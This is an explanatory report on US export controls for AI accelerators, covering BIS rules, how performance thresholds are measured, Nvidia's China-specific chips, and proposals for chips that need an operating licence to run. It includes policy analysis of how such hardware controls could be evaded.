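# US export controls on AI chips and proposals for governable hardware

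## Why AI chips are controlled and how export law works

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the processors that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Sellers need a government licence to ship these chips to China and a number of other countries, and until January 2026 BIS denied applications for China by default. To address a gap in the rules, engineers and policy researchers have proposed governable hardware, meaning chips with built-in functions that would let an outside party verify or limit where a chip is, who uses it and for what.

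### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used in neural networks, the type of program behind current AI models. A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. Running it means multiplying the weights by other numbers and adding up the results, many billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few steps at a time, whereas an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once. The best-known accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images. Researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks between about 2010 and 2012.

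Training means adjusting a model's weights against data until it performs well, which takes so much arithmetic that developers have to use many chips. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second might average 40 per cent of that, since it spends part of its time waiting for data. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 790 years, to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each working at the same rate, would finish in 29 days. They must constantly exchange intermediate results to do this, so developers put them in one place and join them with very fast links. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data quickly.

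Serving a finished model to the public takes many chips for a different reason. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory, which is more than one AI chip holds. Each copy therefore needs several chips, and a popular service runs many copies at once.

This need for hardware makes chips attractive to a regulator. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power with the other two technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or an algorithm, and the original owner still has it. A chip is a physical object, so a seller can withhold it. Large training runs are hard to hide because they take thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Regulators can also count chips and look up their speed on a data sheet.

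The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the accelerators on the open market. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and three firms (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) make nearly all the HBM. A government with influence over these companies can affect almost every advanced chip in the world, but it has no comparable influence over data or algorithms.

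Sastry and colleagues also cautioned that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and that some specialised systems, including ones with military uses, need little computing power to begin with. Their claim that computing power is easy to measure and verify holds much better for a chip's published specifications than for a chip installed in someone else's building.

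### The stated aims and China's objection

The US government gave its reasons for the controls in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began them. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using advanced computing for calculations to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their rights. As an example, BIS cited four Chinese organisations that it had put under trade restrictions in 2015 over supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive work.

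A year later, the emphasis had shifted towards AI itself. In the revised rule of October 2023, BIS (2023) wrote that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also cited the governing statute's statement that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, but mainly to explain why it had tried to keep the controls narrow and spare American firms.

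The US aim of keeping a lead in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) is clearest in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, summarised the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving cooperative countries access to the best American models and the chip clusters needed to train them. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of certain models. It exempted any model trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best openly published one, so the control covered only models more advanced than any a foreign developer could download. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

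China opposes the controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Vincent Chow, *South China Morning Post*, 2026) reports how the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to three export control bills then before Congress. Liu Chang, the embassy's spokesperson, said that markets and the choices of businesses had formed the world's supply chains, and told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Liu was in effect accusing the United States of economic containment in the name of security, although Liu did not use that phrase.

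The charge has some merit, because the controls do not single out military buyers. A Chinese hospital needs the same licence for an advanced chip as a weapons laboratory does. BIS argued in 2022, when justifying the parallel limits on chipmaking, that China deliberately removes the barriers between its civilian and military sectors, so a supplier often cannot tell which use an item will serve. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can distinguish civil from military use once a chip has arrived, and a government that cannot do so has to either refuse or trust nearly every buyer.

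### The legal machinery

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. BIS keeps a list of the items it considers sensitive and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The October 2022 rule created several new entries, including 3A090 for advanced computing chips and 4A090 for computers and assemblies containing such chips. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Performance thresholds determine which chips fall under 3A090.

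Classification comes after a prior question, which is whether American law applies to the item at all. BIS's *Part 734*, the portion of the EAR on their scope, covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 per cent by value. Three kinds of event then matter:

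- an export, which is a shipment or transmission out of the United States
- a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another
- an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country

The most far-reaching provision for AI chips is the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to goods made abroad with American technology. Its version for advanced computing has a product test and a destination test. A listed chip or computer meets the product test if it is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, or if it comes from a foreign plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. In October 2023 BIS widened the destination test from China to several groups of countries, and the text in force in August 2026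 covers any destination worldwide.

Whether a seller needs a licence for an item covered by the EAR depends largely on the destination, and BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and North Korea, in group D:5. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules always name it separately. The October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement for chips to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belong to either of two groups of allies and partners.

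A licence requirement means the seller must ask permission. A separate licence review policy governs how BIS decides, and news reports often confuse the two. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application without a fixed leaning. A policy can also set a presumption of approval. In 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications to send 3A090 chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips to case-by-case review for China and Macau. Sellers of those chips still had to apply, but BIS was more likely to approve.

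Other controls depend on the buyer or the use rather than the item's place on the list. The best known is the Entity List, a register of organisations to which shipments need a licence even when the same goods could go to other buyers in the same country without one. BIS also restricts less powerful chips and computers when they are going into a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country.

Under a further control of this type, in force since November 2023, a company needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the EAR. When BIS then declined to enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, a year after announcing that it would not enforce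 the rule, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied.

Many of these provisions depend on what the seller knows. The EAR define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, in wording BIS quoted in 2004. Deliberately avoiding the facts counts as evidence of such awareness. BIS tells exporters in its guidance to look for "red flags", which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods are headed for an improper user or place. An exporter who ignores them cannot plead ignorance. If an exporter checks properly and is deceived, the chips are still lost, but the exporter is in a much stronger legal position.

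### One server, from design to data centre

Suppose a Californian company designs an accelerator that ends up in a server in Malaysia, with the rules as BIS applied them in mid-2026.

The designer first sends its layout files to TSMC in Taiwan. This is already an export of technology, covered by entry 3E001 of the control list. Taiwan is not in the country groups that BIS chose in 2023, so the controls on advanced chips do not by themselves require a licence.

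TSMC then makes the chip. Even if no part of it has ever been in the United States, the foreign direct product rule brings the chip under the EAR as soon as it exists, because TSMC relies on American software and equipment. The HBM arrives from South Korea. This kind of memory has its own paragraph within 3A090 and needs a licence only when shipped to Macau or a D:5 country, so this shipment doesn't need one.

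A Taiwanese manufacturer buys the finished accelerators and builds eight of them into a server, which falls under 4A090. The sale is an in-country transfer because the chips have a new end user. Shipping the server to Malaysia is a reexport. The January 2026 text of the regulations published by BIS requires a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country, but that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS does not enforce. Malaysia is in none of the D groups.

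In practice, whether a server needs an export licence depends on who owns the data centre. The manufacturer can ship it without a licence if the owner is a Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent, but must apply for one if the ultimate parent is in Beijing. To check ownership, the manufacturer may have only corporate records and the buyer's own statements, both of which a deceptive buyer will have prepared to hide the real owner.

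The law still applies to the server once it is running. Selling it to another firm in Kuala Lumpur is an in-country transfer, while shipping it to Shenzhen is a reexport and needs a licence. A customer in Shenzhen can also rent time on it over a network without any hardware moving. But no US customs form or export filing need record any of these events, and the chip works equally well for whoever has it. American officials can inspect goods abroad after delivery, within the limits of the host country's law. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. The conditions it published in the Federal Register in January 2026 require the recipient of a licensed chip in China to screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. BIS has to rely on the recipient's word that it does this or inspect for itself.

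One provision of the EAR still applies to equipment after it is sold. Since December 2024, BIS has controlled software keys that let a customer use hardware, or renew the right to use it, in the same way as the hardware itself. If BIS imposes a licence requirement on a customer after the original delivery, the next key needs a licence too. This gives the government some control over machines that stop working without a new key, but the AI accelerators Nvidia and AMD sell keep working without one. The government's control over ordinary chips is therefore still strongest at the point of sale, even though the controls are meant to address who has the chips, and what they do with them, in the years afterward.

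## How the rules came to measure a chip, 2022 to 2023

BIS controls chips by performance rather than by product name, so which chips are covered depends on how it measures performance. It introduced one measure in October 2022 and replaced it a year later, after Nvidia had built two chips for China that fell just outside the first.

### The test of October 2022

The original version of entry 3A090 took effect on 21 October 2022. It covered only chips that met two conditions, one for calculation and one for communication. For calculation, BIS multiplied the chip's speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) by the bit length of the operation and set the limit at 4,800. For communication, it set the limit at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting all the data the chip could exchange with other chips in both directions, except traffic with volatile memory, the working memory that feeds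 the processor.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can typically do 600 trillion on 8-bit ones, and BIS used these figures as its example of a chip at the limit. Multiplying speed by bit length therefore gives about the same result whichever speed a manufacturer advertises. For the A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, Nvidia lists 1,248 TOPS at 4 bits, 624 at 8 bits and 312 at 16 bits, and the product is 4,992 in each case. The A100's high-speed links to other chips, called NVLink, carry 600 GB/s, according to Nvidia's data sheet. The two limits fit the A100 so closely that BIS almost certainly chose them with that chip in mind.

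BIS told exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. This made the rule easy to apply, since nobody had to test a chip, but BIS was therefore regulating a theoretical peak that chips rarely reach in use.

The rules included a communication limit because large training runs need fast links between chips. The limit also left gaming cards unrestricted, many of which calculate quickly but have no such links.

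### The A800 and the H800

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could keep a chip out of it by failing one, and Nvidia did this by slowing the links. By 8 November 2022, eighteen days after the entry took effect, Chinese server makers were offering a chip called the A800. A Chinese distributor listed its transfer rate as 400 GB/s, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022). Earlier promotional material for one of the servers had used the A100. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. The second point mattered because the rule also covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher rate.

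The A800 could do arithmetic as fast as the A100. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023) lists slower links to other chips as its only difference from the A100.

Nvidia repeated the method with the A100's successor, the H100, whose links it rates at 900 GB/s. In March 2023 an industry source in China told Reuters that the main change in the H800, the version for China, was to cut this rate to about half, or roughly 450 GB/s. Adding the H100's ordinary PCIe connection to the rest of its server, which Nvidia rates at 128 GB/s, gives about 578 GB/s, still under the limit. Nvidia would not tell Reuters how the two chips differed.

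The slower links delayed a Chinese developer's training run more if the chips spent more of it exchanging data. If they spend 20 per cent of a run doing this, cutting the rate from 600 to 400 GB/s makes the whole run take 10 per cent longer, and cutting it to 300 GB/s makes it take 20 per cent longer. Programmers can reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while data is still moving. A slowdown of this size is a nuisance to a well-funded laboratory, and a developer can make up for it by buying more chips.

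BIS came to a similar view in its 2023 rule, writing that certain chips outside the original limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Fortune (2023) described the A800 and H800 as Nvidia's answer to controls that had threatened to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Nvidia broke no rule in making these chips, which it had designed around the two numerical thresholds BIS published.

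### Total processing performance

BIS released the replacement rule on 17 October 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. The new version of 3A090 drops the limit on the transfer rate, so sellers can no longer avoid the control by slowing a chip's links. BIS also rewrote the calculation because exporters had struggled with the old one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, which it answered under 78 topics. One commenter noted that the calculation depended on the word "operations", which BIS had not defined and which the industry uses inconsistently. BIS agreed that the result was ambiguous. Another said that programmable chips have no fixed speed until someone programs them, and asked for a manual. BIS considered writing a guide for practitioners, then decided with its technical advisers to simplify the rule's text instead.

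The 2022 technical notes defined bit length as the highest bit length of any input or output. AI chips commonly multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a 32-bit running total, so a literal reader could multiply the A100's 624 TOPS by 32 and get 19,968, four times the figure BIS evidently intended. The notes also credited some units with 2N − 1 operations for every N inputs. A unit that multiplies one weight by one other number would then count as performing three operations, although the usual data-sheet count is two, a multiplication and an addition.

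The 2023 rule counts one kind of operation, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks consist largely of this step. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an exporter can usually take 2 × MacTOPS straight from the data sheet. The bit length is now that of the larger input to the multiplication, and the size of the running total does not matter. An exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip. If the chip offers several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

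BIS also kept its 2022 convention of using a chip's speed on dense tables of numbers, where the chip skips no multiplications. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

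The new text was clearer, but BIS's explanation of it was not always accurate. When one commenter asked how to add up the transfer rate, BIS replied that it was keeping the transfer-rate limit in the revised 3A090, but the revision had removed it. A transfer-rate limit of 150 GB/s remains in 3A991.p, a less restrictive entry for ordinary chips.

### Performance density

BIS said it added a second measure, performance density, because a buyer could get around a limit on TPP alone by ordering several smaller chips instead of one large one. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers use in their more advanced processes, so it excludes memory dies.

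Density works against this substitution because dividing a chip does not change it. An 800 mm² die with a TPP of 4,800 has a density of 6. If it is divided into two 400 mm² chips, each has a TPP of 2,400 and the same density. A limit of 4,800 on TPP alone would not cover either chip. BIS also set a minimum TPP so as not to control every small, efficient chip, which leaves a narrower loophole. If the same die is divided into four, each chip has a TPP of 1,200, too low for the entry at any density, but the buyer must then link four chips to replace one.

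BIS divided the entry into two tiers:

- **3A090.a** covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b** covers a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

BIS was most concerned about the chips in 3A090.a. It described those in 3A090.b as less powerful, but said a developer with enough resources could still use them to train large AI systems.

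A data-centre chip designed for China with a TPP of 2,400 could escape 3A090.b only if its density was below 1.6, which would take more than 1,500 mm² of silicon. Standard chipmaking tools print dies of up to about 850 mm², so a single-die chip had to stay below 2,400. Between 1,600 and 2,400, its density also had to be under 3.2, which required more than 500 mm² of silicon at a TPP of 1,600 and nearly 750 mm² just under 2,400.

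### Gaming cards and licence exception NAC

These limits would have caught many gaming graphics cards, so a note to 3A090 excludes any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density. The exclusion is less objective than the numerical limits because it depends partly on how the manufacturer markets the chip.

Gaming chips at or above 4,800 remain in 3A090.a, but BIS created a licence exception for them called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which also covers the data-centre chips in 3A090.b. A licence exception lets a seller who meets set conditions ship a controlled item without applying for a licence. To use NAC for China, the seller needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to examine the sale, after which BIS uses its online system either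 to confirm that the seller may use the exception or to tell the seller to apply for a licence. Sellers cannot use NAC for military customers.

In corrections published in April 2024, BIS left the limits in 3A090 unchanged but divided the exception in two. NAC still required notification for exports and reexports to Macau, to countries in group D:5 and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of those places. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covered the other countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and transfers within a country, and required no notification. BIS also began to require sellers to state the chip's TPP and density in each notification and to attach documents showing what the chip was designed for and how it was marketed.

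### Five chips measured

The table applies both versions of the test to five Nvidia chips. The L4 is a small data-centre card, and the RTX 4090 is a gaming card. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. For the H100, L4 and RTX 4090, the rates are half Nvidia's advertised figures, because those assume sparsity. The H20's rate comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The die areas are Nvidia's published figures for the underlying silicon, assuming the H20 uses the same die as the H100.

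| Chip | Dense 8-bit rate (trillion per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 242.5 | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 | Outside | 3A090.a, through density |
| RTX 4090 | 660.5 | 5,284 | 608.5 | 8.7 | Outside | 3A090.a, eligible for NAC |
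| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |

BIS added performance density with chips like the L4 in mind. The L4's TPP is well under half the old limit, but eight L4s can do about as much arithmetic as one H100. The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100 and fell outside the 2022 rule only because it has no NVLink. The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the A100 and H100 they were based on, so both moved into 3A090.a.

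The H20 falls outside each part of 3A090.b because it misses one threshold. Its density of 2.9 is within the range that BIS controls for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, but its TPP is 32 (1.3 per cent) too low. Its TPP is high enough for the other part, which begins at 1,600, but its density is about 9 per cent below the required 3.2. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die of 740 mm² or less, the H20 would have needed a licence or a notification. Nvidia stayed under the density limit by using a very large die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. This design is expensive for the performance it provides and would make little commercial sense without the rule.

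These figures come from the trade press because Nvidia did not make an official data sheet easy to find. When a prospective buyer, 12150073, asked for one on the company's developer forum in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, the reply referred them to the sales team. The reported rates are consistent with each other, since 296 at 8 bits and 148 at 16 bits both give 2,368 when multiplied by the bit length.

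Nvidia prepared a second data-centre card for China, the L20, using AD102, the same die design as in the RTX 4090. Guru3D, a hardware news site, reported that Nvidia had adjusted the L20 to the 4,800 limit, but that cannot be the whole explanation. To avoid 3A090.b, a data-centre card with this 608.5 mm² die has to keep its TPP below 1,947, the level at which its density reaches 3.2. A gaming card with the same silicon may go up to 4,800 only because of the exclusion for chips that the maker does not design or market for data centres.

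### What the measure leaves out

With the transfer limit gone, Nvidia could restore the fast links. Guru3D gave the H20's NVLink rate as 900 GB/s, more than twice the A800's and equal to the H100's. A Chinese developer who moved from the H800 to the H20 lost most of each chip's arithmetic speed but regained the communication speed that BIS had tried to limit in 2022.

The more important omission was memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. BIS had excluded memory traffic from the transfer limit in 2022, and neither TPP nor density depends on memory bandwidth. The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second according to TweakTown, compared with 3.35 for the H100 on Nvidia's data sheet. It also has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100.

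This matters most when a language model generates text. The model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights for each one. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, this reading takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 20.9. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond and the H100 less than a tenth of one. For a single user, the H20 therefore produces each token in about 16 per cent less time, although its TPP is 15 per cent of the H100's.

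The advantage shrinks as a service handles more users together, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for every user's next token. On these idealised figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users. The H100 reaches that point at about 295 users, when its total output is nearly seven times what the H20 produces at 37. In practice the chip must also store and read a separate record of each user's conversation. Long conversations therefore limit how many users a chip can serve together, which favours the H20 because it has better memory. The H20 suits some kinds of text generation very well, but it is no substitute for an H100 in a large training run.

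Nvidia's H200 has the same listed arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. Nvidia lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and advertises "2X LLM inference performance" in a data sheet, meaning twice the speed at running large language models. Even if Nvidia overstates the gain, a chip can become considerably more useful without any change in its TPP.

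BIS left memory out of the 2023 limits because it wrote them to catch chips for training AI. In conventional training, the chip reuses each weight many times after reading it, so arithmetic usually matters more than memory. The distinction between training a model and using it to generate text is weaker for newer methods in which a model learns from text it has generated, since generating the text is then part of training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later added controls on high-bandwidth memory, and in 2025 the government also required a licence for the H20.

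### Servers and the ".z" entries

Few buyers receive a bare chip, and a server with even one 3A090 chip falls under 4A090. A commenter objected that this was too broad for a civilian product containing a single controlled chip. BIS refused to change the rule because sellers could then avoid the control by installing the chip in something else. But it said that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, and that it classifies equipment such as network security and DNA sequencing appliances elsewhere. BIS also did not mean to control telecommunications equipment. A commenter had worried about this because the 2022 notes counted "bit-manipulation operations", a phrase broad enough to cover what a router does.

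Many computers and chips already belonged to other entries on the control list, often because they encrypt data. In 2022 BIS used a catch-all phrase to cover any of these that met or exceeded the limits of 3A090 or 4A090. Exporters complained that their compliance systems could not handle an item that stayed in one entry but needed a licence because of another. In 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with a new paragraph, marked ".z", in each of nine existing entries. A computer that belongs in 5A002 because of its encryption, for instance, goes into 5A002.z if it also contains a chip above the limits. BIS chose z, which no entry was using, so that exporters and customs officials could recognise these items at once.

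The new paragraphs introduced mistakes, which BIS corrected in April 2024. Some powerful computers in entry 4A003 had long needed a licence for every country except Canada. When BIS moved those containing a 3A090 chip into 4A003.z, it left them with only the narrower requirement for AI chips, which did not apply to many destinations. As a result, these computers became easier to export if they contained a restricted AI chip. BIS restored the older controls. It also filled in paragraph 4A090.b, which covers computers containing 3A090.b chips and had been left blank by accident, and deleted references in eleven entries to a note it had dropped before publication.

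### Complaints about breadth

The need for these repairs supports a complaint that BIS had rejected six months earlier. A commenter had said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade out of caution. BIS denied that the rule was so complex, but simplified parts of it anyway. It also argued in its replies that a focused control can be more complex than a broad one, such as a ban on exports to a whole country. 3A090 fits that description, since the exclusion for gaming cards, the second tier and licence exception NAC all make the text longer but allow more trade than a single low limit would.

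Others questioned whether the controls would achieve their purpose. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. BIS said it shared the concern about an uneven playing field and intended to keep the controls as focused as possible. Another commenter argued that China's military relies mainly on older, domestically made chips. BIS accepted that this might be true of certain weapons, but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design weapons.

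Companies also asked for more notice. BIS answered that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. It gave about 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 changes. It also asked for comments on how to adjust the limits to exclude chips that raise no concern about training large AI systems. In addition, it sought comments on technical features that could stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips for such training.

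## The first designs for chips that need a licence to run, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023, BIS asked for features that would keep buyers from combining controlled chips to train large "dual-use AI foundation models". These are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, with both civil and military applications. BIS wrote that chips with a suitable feature "could then be exempted from these ECCNs", meaning 3A090 and 4A090. Such an exemption would have let a company sell a chip as fast as the H100 to China without a licence under either entry, as long as the chip could not join a large cluster.

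BIS sketched one such feature. A seller would combine up to 256 accelerators, with their processors and network cards, into a product whose parts exchange data quickly. Data transfer between the product and anything outside it would be limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction, whereas the links of a single H100 carry 900 GB/s. Limiting one direction is enough because groups of chips that train a model together must both send and receive results. Each device would prove its identity to the others with a digital signature, using a secret key stored in a tamper-proof part of the chip. BIS asked for proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, estimates of time and cost, and evidence of demand.

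Comments closed on 18 December 2023, and two American research organisations published detailed proposals the following month. At RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues wrote the 81-page paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They took its subtitle almost word for word from the heading of BIS's request. According to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they examined which export control aims such mechanisms could support, how attackers might defeat them and how designers might respond. They proposed two designs, offline licensing and the fixed set.

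### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds an unspent operating licence. This is a small digital file that the chip itself reads, and it is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. The body that issues the files is the licensor, which could be a government agency. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the parts of the design as licences, meters that record how much the chip is used, and throttling, which slows or stops it. They work together as follows:

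1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a number unique to the chip and the licensor's public key in memory that nobody can later change. The chip can use the public key to check the licensor's signature but not to produce one.
2. The owner sends the chip's number to the licensor. If the licensor approves, it writes a licence containing that number, a serial number and an allowance of work. It signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret.
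3. The chip checks the file. It rejects a licence that has a bad signature, is meant for another chip, or has a serial number no higher than the last one it used. The owner therefore cannot forge a licence, share it among several chips or use it twice.
4. While the chip runs, a counter subtracts the work done from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or drops to a much lower speed until the owner loads a new licence.

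Kulp and colleagues listed several things the counter could measure, including running time, energy, multiply-accumulates and data moved to or from memory. The choice determines which uses the licence limits. A counter on the fast links between chips, for instance, mainly limits work spread across several chips. The chips do not need a permanent network connection, so the owner of a data centre cut off from the internet can email a list of chip numbers and carry the new files in by hand.

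Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 1,000 chips, each running at 1.5 billion clock cycles per second. The licensor wants to review the owner every month, so each licence allows 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles, or 30 days of continuous use. On day 10 a manager secretly sells 200 of the chips to a buyer in Shenzhen. If the chips keep their unused cycles while switched off, they will work for another 20 days and then stop. To keep them running, the manager has to apply for new licences for all 1,000 chips, falsely stating that they are all still in Malaysia, and send the sold chips' licence files to Shenzhen, where they will work because each file works on its own chip in any location.

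The smuggler would therefore have to repeat the fraud every month, which gives investigators more chances to detect it. But the licences do not stop the diversion as long as the licensor believes the applicant. The licensor needs inspections, or another way to check where a chip is, to find out whether the applicant is telling the truth.

### The fixed set

The fixed set, RAND's other design, resembles the feature BIS had sketched. The manufacturer assembles a group of chips and records which ones belong to it. Before two chips can exchange data at high speed, each must prove its membership to the other with a secret key. All other traffic has to use a slow connection. The chips also check for changes, such as altered firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) or an extra chip in the group, and shut down if they find any.

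This limits the size of a training cluster because of how chips share the work. In each step of a typical run, every chip processes different data and calculates changes to the model's weights. The chips then average these changes before starting the next step. If the averaging takes too long, adding chips brings no benefit.

A set of 256 chips, each averaging the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second used earlier for a single chip, needs about 113 days for a training run of 10²⁴ operations and just over three years for one of 10²⁵. A buyer with 40 sets could finish the larger run in about 28 days if fast links joined them all. If the model has 100 billion weights and each training step requires 10¹⁹ operations, one set does the arithmetic for a step in 98 seconds, and 40 sets sharing it need only 2.4 seconds. But each of the 40 sets must then send its proposed changes to the weights through a 1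 GB/s connection. At two bytes per change, that is 200 gigabytes and takes 200 seconds, so the 40 sets together are slower than one set working alone.

The result depends on averaging after every step. If the buyer lets each set work independently for 500 steps before averaging, the sets calculate for about 1,220 seconds and communicate for 200, so they lose only 14 per cent of their time. Each step might improve the model less, but researchers have been reducing that penalty. O'Gara and colleagues warned that better methods of training over slow connections could let a developer join many sets. They thought this was a greater threat to limits on cluster size than to licensing.

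They also noted that an attacker might not have to break every chip. A few compromised devices in each set could carry the averaged changes between sets while the others followed the rules. Data might also travel through the servers' ordinary processors instead of the restricted links, though more slowly.

A fixed set does little to restrict the use of a finished model. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, 256 chips have about 20 terabytes, enough for several copies of a model with a trillion weights. Generated text takes up a few bytes per word, so a 1 GB/s connection can carry far more of it than the set could produce. BIS knew that buyers could still do a lot with these chips, and wrote in its request that the feature should allow small and medium-scale training. But BIS had also cited weapons design and surveillance in the October 2022 rule, and neither necessarily requires training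 a very large model. An exemption for fixed sets would have let Chinese buyers obtain fast chips for those purposes.

### A licence delivered by firmware, April 2024

Kulp and colleagues had surveyed the possibilities. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, James Petrie (2024) asked how quickly a manufacturer could introduce the simplest kind of offline licensing. Petrie proposed putting it in the firmware, which a manufacturer can replace without changing the chip. Petrie specified a design but did not build it.

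This version counts clock cycles because they closely approximate time in use and every AI chip can already count them. The chip checks for a valid licence when it starts. If there is none, it displays an error message and does not run calculations.

The chip must have three security features:

- firmware verification, which checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware before the chip starts
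- rollback protection, which records the oldest acceptable version so that an owner cannot reinstall firmware without the licence check
- secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner cannot rewrite, for storing the chip's number and a record of used licences

Petrie inferred from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 already has firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory. The brief mentions the first two, and rollback protection requires some secure memory. Nvidia's public documents did not show how much of that memory was free.

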